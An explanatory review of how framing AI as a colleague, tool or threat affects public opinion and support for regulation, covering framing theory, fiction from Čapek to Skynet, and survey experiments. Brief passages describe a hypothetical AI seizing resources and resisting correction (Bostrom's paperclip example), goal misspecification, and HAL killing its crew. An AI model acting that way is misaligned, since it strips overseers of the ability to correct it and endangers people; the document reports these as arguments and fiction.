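# How framing AI as a colleague or a threat affects public opinion, research and safety policy

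## What are the colleague and threat framings, and where did they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating a letter. People tend to compare these systems to something more familiar, and two comparisons have lasted a long time. In one, AI is a danger that people must contain, and the usual example is the killer machine of the *Terminator* films. In the other, AI is a colleague that takes on part of the work. A plainer description treats AI as a tool, like a drill or a spreadsheet.

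Politicians, executives and researchers argue over these descriptions because they expect them to have consequences. Alarm might push a government to regulate, or it might draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Calling a useful program a colleague might encourage office workers to adopt it, or lead them to stop checking its output. Social scientists have tested some of these causal claims carefully and others hardly at all.

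### What a frame is

Communication scholars call such a description a frame. Many start from Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993), under which to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection favours a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what to do. Entman's example was American news during the cold war. Reporters presented foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and endorsed US support for the other side. A frame may include only some of these four elements, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

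Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. In equivalence framing, the facts stay the same and only the words change. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of a journalist who can report the same poll as two-thirds of voters in favour or one-third against. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, compared with 22 percent when it read "400 people will die".

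Emphasis framing means stressing some facts over others. Entman cites surveys on AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question emphasized civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, objected to using "framing" for both presenting the same facts differently and presenting different facts. If two groups read different facts and form different opinions, one set of facts may simply have been more persuasive. They thought Entman's definition was too loose, and said loose usage made framing effects look "much more widespread and powerful than they actually are". In their account, a frame works only on people who already hold a mental pattern that fits it.

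The objection applies to most of what people say about AI. "AI could end humanity" and "AI will do your paperwork" are different claims about the world, so a study that compares them measures the effects of emphasis and persuasion together. The closest thing to an equivalence frame is an experiment that shows everyone identical output from the same program and changes only the label, for example from "tool" to "colleague", though the label still implies something about how capable the program is.

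### Three descriptions, and the policies they do not settle

The threat frame presents AI as a danger to people, whether through rebellion, accident, misuse or loss of control. Its best-known recent example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, issued in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes three of the elements on Entman's list: a problem, a judgement of its seriousness and the outline of a remedy. It omits the cause, so readers are free to draw on films to imagine how AI would bring about extinction.

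The colleague frame presents AI as a coworker, teammate or partner that shares work and goals with people. When OpenAI launched its Frontier platform in February 2026, it promised to take companies from "isolated use cases" to "AI coworkers that work across the business". The platform manages agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI described giving these agents onboarding and feedback, as a manager would with a new hire. In OpenAI's account, the models are already capable enough, and companies fall behind because of how they build and run their agents.

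The tool frame treats AI as an instrument and holds its user responsible for the result. Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, argued for this frame in the Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*: "We tend to project agency on to tools and machines." Cave pointed out that thousands of hours of human work, which the reader never sees, lie behind a convincing piece of machine-written text.

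Following older work on nuclear power, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish a frame from a position for or against an issue, and warn against sorting these into one frame for regulation and two against. Two news stories they cite both treated AI as a matter of public accountability, but one supported funding AI research for national security and the other supported banning government use of facial recognition.

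Calling AI a colleague or a threat does not settle how to treat it. Employers put human colleagues on probation, limit their access to the accounts and audit their expenses, and still call them colleagues. OpenAI's announcement of its AI coworkers likewise offers "clear permissions and boundaries". The threat framing can support building AI as well as restricting it. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the country should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster, even if badly. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, reads the remark as an argument for competing, because it invites listeners to picture a world where the other side has Terminators and the United States does not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while running companies that build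 AI. A poll that asks only whether AI is dangerous therefore cannot distinguish people who support a moratorium from people who support a larger defence budget.

### The film monster and the argument about goals

The Terminator image is an unusual version of the threat frame because it depicts AI as malicious and gives it a human form. Skynet, a defence network, becomes sentient and tries to wipe out humanity with killers that look like people.

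The argument about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, does not depend on either. It starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. The Cambridge Alumni Magazine gives the example of a driverless car told to get from A to B as fast as it can. The car might run red lights and cause an accident, not out of malice but because its instructions didn't rule that out. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend.

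The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment imagines the same error in a more capable system, a very powerful one whose goal is to make paperclips. It could make more of them if it had more materials and computing power and if nobody could switch it off. It therefore has reason to seize resources and resist correction, and people die because they are in the way. A great many other goals would give the system the same reason to seize resources and resist correction.

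Several steps here are open to doubt. Capable systems may not pursue goals so single-mindedly, or developers may catch the error while the system is still weak. These are serious objections, and they differ from the objection that machines have no motive to hate us. The City AM op-ed *Malevolent superintelligence?* conflates them. It attributes to Bostrom the belief that intelligent machines "will be hostile to us", then offers the paperclip machine as the absurd proof. The point of that example is that the machine is not hostile.

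The mix-up matters in practice because people with the film in mind watch for anger and robots, while people with the argument in mind worry about badly specified goals in software that may have no body.

Present harms are a separate category that covers damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and asks governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. Reynolds is less sure that people can attend to both. He thinks talk of Terminators hides the more mundane uses of AI that already shape who lives and dies, and he cites the software company Palantir's claim that its products inform targeting decisions in Ukraine.

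### Rebels, from the stage to Skynet

Stories of artificial servants are far older than computers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It begins with Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has loyal golden attendants with intelligence in their hearts. Talos, the bronze giant who throws stones at pirates off Crete, is also loyal, although he could be called the first killer robot. In medieval times, the scholar Roger Bacon was rumoured to have a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales end in mishap, sometimes with a terrified layman smashing the head.

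The modern story of a creation revolting against its maker owes most to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although the creature is flesh rather than a machine. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", moved the story to a factory and made the creations workers who destroy their masters.

By the 1940s journalists were applying the plot to real machines. A 2018 essay on Oxford University Press's blog collects their reactions to the first computers. They warned that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products", or live on as "moronic button-pushers" in the service of superior minds. The press found a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Extinction, unemployment and the comparison with nuclear weapons all appeared in print decades before the first Terminator film.

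HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), differs from the other machines in this line. It has no humanoid body, and the astronauts treat it as a colleague until it starts killing them to protect the mission. Its story is closer to the argument about goals than to Čapek. *The Terminator* (1984) returned to humanoid machines at war with people. Much of the reason for the humanoid form is practical. As the Royal Society's participants observed, film needs actors, and a machine that an actor can play gives the audience someone to watch.

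### Partners, from the fig wasp to the organisation chart

The founding text of the colleague framing is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. It opens with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, two unlike organisms that cannot live without each other. Licklider wanted people and computers to form a similar partnership. He contrasted this with the older "mechanically extended man", whose machines were extensions of the arm or the eye. This is the tool framing, which Licklider thought too limited. He wanted people to reason with a computer as they would with a colleague who is good at the things they are not.

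In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by hunting for information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but he still thought these were jobs for a machine. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions.

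Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The paper that gave computing its picture of the machine as a colleague therefore also contains, in passing, the premise that worries people who write about existential risk.

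*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) ranked the machine lower, as a junior employee. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, imagined an architect at a screen with a computer he called the "clerk", which draws the hillside, fetches catalogue data and works out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. His theory, however, treats computers as tools. It classes them as "artifacts", which, along with language, method and training, extend what a person can do.

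Today's product names have the same ambiguity. GitHub named its 2021 programming assistant Copilot, after the person who sits beside the pilot, and Microsoft then used the name across its office software. Since then, the titles given to AI have become more senior. *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues*, a page from the business school MIT Sloan, advises companies to look beyond individual tools and manage AI as part of the team. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that by July 2026 more companies were putting agents on the organisation chart.

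Not all workers have adopted the colleague framing. In a Microsoft survey reported in Petri's *Microsoft’s Work Trend Index Highlights How AI Agents Are Reshaping the Future*, 52 percent of respondents saw AI as a tool that takes commands and 46 percent as a thought partner. The metaphor also has problems when AI does act like a teammate. *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (Terry, 2026) describes an agent that worked on its own initiative across several teams at a large technology company. Its presence upset unwritten rules of collaboration, and staff had to renegotiate how far to trust it and what to keep for themselves. Licklider's colleague was meant to help one person think, whereas the 2026 agent works among many people, who may disagree about who is responsible for it.

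### Hopes that come with fears attached

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. In each pair, the question is who has control. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear redundancy. They hope for a machine that satisfies their desires but fear that they will then have no use for each other. They hope for power over enemies but fear that the power will turn on them.

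In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal offered an explanation for the pairing. A machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil such hopes, and those qualities would also let it choose not to. Unlike a drill, any machine that can stand in for a colleague can probably refuse, so the threat framing may describe the same machine as the colleague framing, but in the case where the hope fails.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented the eight ideas to a sample of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Respondents who had heard of AI rated their feelings on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited. The researchers counted the bottom three points as concern and the top three as excitement.

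| Idea | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
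| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Two of the supposed hopes, smarter weapons and AI as "the perfect friend", frightened more people than they pleased. The reaction to the second suggests that warmth alone does not make people welcome a machine. The popular idea was ease, meaning computers doing more chores, which is close to the tool frame.

For the uprising figure, respondents saw a statement that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". It did not mention robots or hatred, so the 45 percent who were concerned did not necessarily fear robots like those in *The Terminator*. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Films can shape answers that don't mention them, but this survey had no way to detect that. Its designers acknowledged that its wording also blurred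 obsolescence and alienation.

### Is the fear Western?

*Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, a 2018 Royal Society press release, reflects a common view that the threat image is Western and that Japanese culture portrays machines as friendlier. It contrasts the hyper-aggressive Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics, and says Japanese fiction more often shows the machine as a friend or tool. However, the workshop report behind the press release covers the English-speaking West, so the report offers little support for the claim about Japan.

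The Western half is weaker than it looks. In a post for the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter listed armed robots that American audiences love, including R2-D2 and Lieutenant Commander Data of *Star Trek*. The best example comes from the *Terminator* series itself. In the second film, a reprogrammed machine of the same model protects a child and sacrifices itself to save humanity. Readers fairly replied that good robots in these stories often earn their place by fighting bad ones. In any case, examples cannot establish how common friendly or menacing robots are, and Brewer and colleagues note that the studies that find menace dominant in science fiction did not count portrayals systematically.

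The Royal Society's contrast and Carpenter's list are both about characters in stories, so neither can show how people in Japan and the West feel about such machines. To find out whether Japanese audiences fear AI less, researchers would have to ask comparable samples in each country the same questions.

### From a description to an accident

Much of the debate about AI relies on the same inference, from what stories contain to what effects they have. Cave and Dihal argue that perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate the technology. That is plausible, but a survey of 300 works cannot test it. The claim depends on at least three steps: a frame changes attitudes, those attitudes change a political or research decision, and that decision changes how safe AI is in use.

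Testing the first link requires framing experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different presentations and compare their answers. Without random assignment, a correlation between watching science fiction and fearing AI may only show that people who already worry about AI choose to watch more of it. A good experiment also checks whether the effect lasts for weeks and survives an opposing message, since people outside the laboratory hear competing messages. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

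The second link requires different methods, because researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments. The evidence has to come from documents, votes and budgets. The timing must fit, and there must be some reason to think that the decision would otherwise have gone differently. A quotation alone is not enough. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal remarks that a 100-page US Navy report refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. This shows that the authors had Asimov in mind, but not that the Navy bought or cancelled anything because of him.

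To test the third link, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the decision, such as errors caught, accidents avoided or dangerous behaviour by AI systems. A decision may not change these outcomes, because a law can go unenforced and a funded research programme can fail.

A framing's effect also shrinks at each step from public opinion to policy to safety. In a hypothetical case, a campaign raises the chance that a safety law passes by 5 percentage points, and the law would cut serious accidents by 20 percent. The campaign's expected effect is a 1 percent cut in accidents (0.05 × 0.20), however much it moved opinion polls. The effect can also change direction. A threat framing that greatly increases public fear could make safety worse if that fear leads a government to race its rivals.

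Framing can also have effects without first changing public opinion. A manager who introduces a program as a teammate may change how closely staff check its work the same day, without any new law. AI systems also learn from human-written text, which includes a century of stories about robots that turn on their makers.

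## Do Terminator images and science fiction make people fear AI?

One of the clearest disputes over the Terminator image is about weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Critics of the campaign call its name a scare tactic that makes people think of a robot apocalypse instead of a hard legal and technical question. If they are right, people should oppose the weapons more when a pollster calls them killer robots.

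### The killer-robot label

Charli Carpenter tested this with a YouGov survey, described on Duck of Minerva, that asked 1,000 US citizens about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half read a question in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question, on the proposed ban, used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers, with any gaps within the margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons under every wording, and nearly 40 percent of the whole sample opposed them strongly.

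With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test could have missed a smaller effect. It could also have missed opposing effects, since the average might not change if the phrase alarms some people and amuses others. A reader of Carpenter's post worried that such comic-book language would make the issue easier to belittle.

Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a fuller analysis in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half answered afterwards. Answering first works as a prime, a cue that brings the films and series to mind just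 before people give their views.

Neither the label nor the prime had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and thinking about films beforehand increased opposition only among the most devoted viewers. Pintér, in a Hungarian-language review of research on science fiction and AI, adds that viewers of frightening franchises such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*.

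Pintér dates the survey to 2013 and names YouGov as the pollster. Carpenter's wording test therefore probably used the same respondents, and the two null results for the label should count as one.

The result for devoted viewers is the best evidence here that films matter. Young and Carpenter could not randomise how many films people had watched, but they did randomise the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among primed fans is hard to explain by differences between fans and other people. However, the result comes from a small part of the sample, and the order of the questions may also have changed which films people remembered seeing, and so who counted as a fan.

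When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. Those groups should be the least likely to rely on films for their opinions about weapons, though films may still have influenced some of them without their noticing.

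Opinion on these weapons does change when people learn something relevant. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had described machines that turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She is right that Horowitz's scenarios cannot show what people think unprompted, but they do suggest that the label failed because a nickname, unlike a military need, gives people no reason to change their minds.

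### Pictures of Skynet

Unlike the weapons survey, which tested only words, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) also tested pictures in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, and they asked about AI in general. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 US adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Most also read that some people think AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" sentence), that some think it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence), or both.

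The researchers combined each text with each of four picture conditions: no picture, the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or menacing film AIs. The film images were the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scoring of the ban question and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

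| Text shown | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The only statistically significant difference in support was between readers of the hopeful text and readers of the alarming one, at 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed reliably from people who read only the definition. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful text would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

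The pictures had no significant effect overall (p = 0.25), but their effect depended on the sentence shown with them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the alarming one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unsure what to make of a picture relied on the sentence beside it.

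The half-point gap probably overstates what the Terminator added. It compares groups that differed in both text and picture, and those groups were the highest and lowest of 16, each with roughly 120 people. Even if no text or picture had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 groups that size would typically differ by about 0.3 points. In the study's favour, the extremes were the two pairings one would expect in advance, and the overall interaction between text and picture was statistically significant. Even the least supportive group stayed slightly above the midpoint, on the side of support.

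In a University of Delaware thesis that used the same two frames, Obozintsev found no discernible effect of either one on opinions about AI. Participants still mentioned killer robots from entertainment when they described AI in their own words.

### A whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used full-length films, which are closer to the experience of going to the cinema than a sentence or a still picture. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and has no robots. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

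People who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and almost all of that gain remained after two weeks. They were not reliably more willing to use one: the difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. The study was too small to rule out a useful gain or a modest loss in willingness.

The researchers emphasise an indirect route, in which students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel that it fitted their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use it. But only the film was assigned at random. The later steps are correlations between answers to questions that overlap heavily. One asked whether care robots were in line with the student's principles, and another asked whether the student could imagine using one.

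The robot in this film is a friend, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of threatening robots like the Terminator. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology created through human hubris might have had a more negative effect. The experiment does show that one film can give people a lasting impression of a machine without detectably changing how they feel about using it.

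### What surveys of viewers can show

Surveys can cover years of viewing, but they don't assign viewing at random, and their results conflict. Pintér describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, in which people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after adjustment for demographics. About 26 percent of the sample reported moderate or high fear.

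Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and support for AI. In autumn 2020, they resurveyed 1,205 people who had taken the March survey containing the picture experiment. Taking each person's earlier opinion into account, they found that science-fiction fans had not changed their minds more than others. With other factors held constant, the most and least frequent viewers differed by only about 0.06 points on the five-point support scale.

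Some groups differed from that average. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science-fiction fans were predicted to be more supportive than people who avoided the genre (2.89 against 2.30). Among fans, those who often talked about technology with family, friends or co-workers were predicted to be far less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news made the menacing films seem implausible, while those films made better conversation than the friendly ones. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and all the interactions together added less than one percentage point to the variation the model explained.

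The two surveys can both be right, because a person may find AI frightening and still want the government to fund research on it.

Even a strong link between viewing and fear would leave the cause uncertain. Worried people may choose to watch more of these films and also remember more of them when a pollster asks. A third trait, such as a fascination with technology, could affect both what people watch and what they think. Regular viewers of science fiction tend to view gene editing and even uploading human minds to computers more favorably, although films often show such inventions going wrong. This is easier to explain if the genre attracts people who like new technology. The panel partly addresses the problem by accounting for people's initial opinions, but it cannot rule out a trait that keeps pushing those opinions in one direction.

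A resemblance between people's fears and film plots is even weaker evidence. Horstmann and Krämer (2019) point out in *Great Expectations?* that people worry about robots replacing them or escaping control, as in the films. But screenwriters may have borrowed fears that were already common, like those in the press of the 1940s.

Other influences may matter more. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* compares trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat, media use and knowledge as explanations of opinion about AI among 981 US adults. Trust was the strongest predictor. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* uses US surveys from 2024 and 2025 and leaves open whether media exposure causes the negative views it reports.

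### Decades of films against one reminder

People who blame Hollywood for fear of AI usually mean the cumulative effect of many films rather than any single one. This is close to cultivation, a theory that the communication scholars George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in 1976. They argued that television shapes people's sense of reality by repeating the same patterns for years. *Optimus Primed* (2020) applies the theory to robots. In its account, each portrayal adds to a mental model, which people then use to interpret the machines they meet.

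An experiment that briefly shows people a Terminator picture cannot measure the effect of decades of films. Suppose 40 years of films had raised opposition to AI by ten percentage points across the whole population. That increase would already be present in both the group that sees the picture and the control group, so comparing their averages would cancel it out and leave only the effect of the reminder. A null result would show that the reminder added little, but films could still have had a large effect long before, or none at all.

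Researchers also cannot easily find people whom the films have not reached. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates outside science and engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. A student in Budapest told them, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight denied that it had influenced them, but seven of those eight still referred to it.

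In the 2020 US survey, by contrast, only 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people out of 1,936 named *Terminator* or Skynet. Much of the difference must come from the questions. The American respondents were asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, while the Budapest interviewers spent half an hour or more with each student and asked for the worst future the student could imagine.

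Most of the students thought the films' plots held some truth but exaggerated it, and many thought anything similar was 100 to 200 years away. Yet they could describe a machine takeover in detail, while the good futures they imagined were mostly smart homes and better hospitals. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction affects what people can picture more than what they expect. They also suggest that people may dismiss real risks because those risks sound like film plots, in which case the Terminator image could make some people less worried.

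Fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction increased support for radical and violent political action, though the experiments were not about AI.

The null results rule out a large effect of the killer-robot label on Americans in 2013. They also rule out the charge that campaigners' language created the opposition to autonomous weapons, because respondents disliked the weapons just as much when they were described in military jargon. The results make it unlikely that adding a Terminator picture to an article changes general support for AI much. There could still be an effect of a few points, a stronger one among devoted fans, or a slow one that built up over decades.

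The label, picture and film experiments measured attitudes that are now out of date. They all took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when most participants had little experience of AI beyond Siri or Alexa. By 2024–25 the students in Budapest relied less on films and more on their own use of chatbots, and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

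## Do warnings or hopeful messages about AI change support for regulation?

Feelings about AI are a poor guide to what people want governments to do, so the most useful experiments measure support for regulation directly. People who fear AI may still oppose a law about it, for instance because they distrust the government that would enforce it, and people who enjoy using a chatbot may want inspectors at the company that made it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found a similar mismatch between feelings and policy views in an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Hands-on use of generative AI made people more positive about the technology and also more supportive of progressive social policy.

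Since ChatGPT appeared, several studies have tested whether warnings or hopeful messages about AI change support for regulation. Some use longer texts than the single sentences in the 2020 picture experiment, which changed opinion only slightly.

### Articles for and against AI

In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University gave about 3,000 US adults one of three texts to read. The first was a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The second covered the same topics pessimistically, warning, for example, that students might stop learning to write. The control group read a one-sentence definition of AI.

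Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI. People who had read the warning gave ratings 0.21 points higher than the control group (p = 0.008, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). The hopeful article did not detectably lower the ratings. Beliefs about what AI would do to jobs, schools and hospitals changed much more, by 0.80 points after the warning and 0.40 after the hopeful article.

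The comparison with the control group is flawed because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more patient than the control group, and patient people may care more about regulation. But the rule covered both articles, and only the warning raised support, so patience probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The warning also combined many risks, so we can't tell which one mattered.

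Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about a single topic, AI's effect on energy use. They recruited 2,142 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to read a hopeful text, a warning or no text. The hopeful text described how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent in combination with other policies. The warning was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Half the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news article, but the type of source made little difference to the answers.

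Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the differences from the group that read nothing.

| Question | After the hopeful text | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidise AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8 | −10.5 |

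Brodeur and colleagues found that support for regulation rose 5.4 points after the warning (p = 0.027). It fell 4.2 points after the positive messages, but that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They overstate this second result in their abstract by writing that positive messages lowered support, though they acknowledge later that it was not significant. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That choice is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.054 and 0.14, and neither result would then pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

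Opinion on regulation moved about a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment, possibly because someone can think AI will help the climate and still want rules for the companies that build it. The hopeful text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, probably because it was about saving energy in buildings, which the subsidies would fund.

### From an average to a number of people

It is hard to tell from an average rise of 5.4 points on a 200-point scale how many people switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. If every reader moved by 5.4 points, hardly anyone would have switched. The average would rise by the same amount if 2.7 percent of readers (5.4 ÷ 200) moved from −100 to 100 and everyone else's views stayed the same.

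A better estimate requires the spread of the answers, which can be roughly calculated from the published figures. The p-value for the warning implies a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) of about 2.8 points. With about 430 people in each of the five groups (the four versions of the text and the control), that implies a standard deviation of around 50 points in the individual answers.

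The control group's average was about 42. If the answers followed a bell curve with that average and that spread, about 80 percent of the control group would be above zero, on the side of regulation. Moving the whole curve up by 5.4 points would put about 83 percent above zero, a net gain from the warning of about three people in every 100.

The bell curve is only an approximation, since nobody could answer above 100, but the uncertainty in the estimate matters more. The data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from zero to about 11 points, or zero to six people in 100. A change of three people in 100 could decide a close referendum, but most people here already favoured regulation before they read anything, so the warning mainly enlarged an existing majority.

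### Hope that rules will work

The hopeful texts in both experiments were optimistic about AI. Optimism about people's ability to control AI seems to affect support for regulation differently. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, appeals about existential and catastrophic risk raised support for regulation whether their tone was fearful, hopeful or mixed. The fearful version raised perceived risk the most. The hopeful version raised support for regulation the most, apparently because it also strengthened people's belief that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

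This would help explain why alarming messages change people's beliefs much more than their policy views, because someone who becomes more worried but expects any law to fail has little reason to ask for one.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises other organisations on how to present social issues, tested both kinds of message on a larger scale. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) surveyed 7,867 US adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants in the experimental groups spent at least 30 seconds on one of 32 short messages, while a control group read nothing. Some messages described a future in which companies are held accountable for their AI, some criticised a system rigged by the wealthy, and others only defined AI as a process for finding patterns in data.

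The surveys asked about a long list of policies, including a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm and compulsory audits of the data used to develop it. But the published graphs cover only what people understood about AI. A message comparing AI to an echo of the interests of the powerful increased agreement, by 6.5 percent relative to the control group, that biased generative AI causes harm. The same metaphor without the reference to power increased it by under 2 percent. Explaining how people are involved at every stage of building AI reduced the belief that AI does not need humans by 4 to 6 percent.

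With 32 messages and several outcomes each, chance would produce some statistically significant differences. Much of the fieldwork also took place before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The results are reasonable evidence that a short explanation can correct a misunderstanding, but it is unclear whether correcting it increases support for regulation.

The FrameWorks Institute reports that in six small focus groups in August 2023, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could take over society. They seemed reassured by the statement that AI is not conscious, and the conversation moved to how people use the technology. But a system with a badly specified goal could cause harm without being conscious, so participants may have dismissed a real risk along with the film scenario of a conscious AI taking over.

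### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the existential-risk argument also say that such warnings, even if they persuade people, may draw public concern away from damage that AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, took this view and urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A related complaint, which survey experiments cannot test, is that the warnings divert research effort and money.

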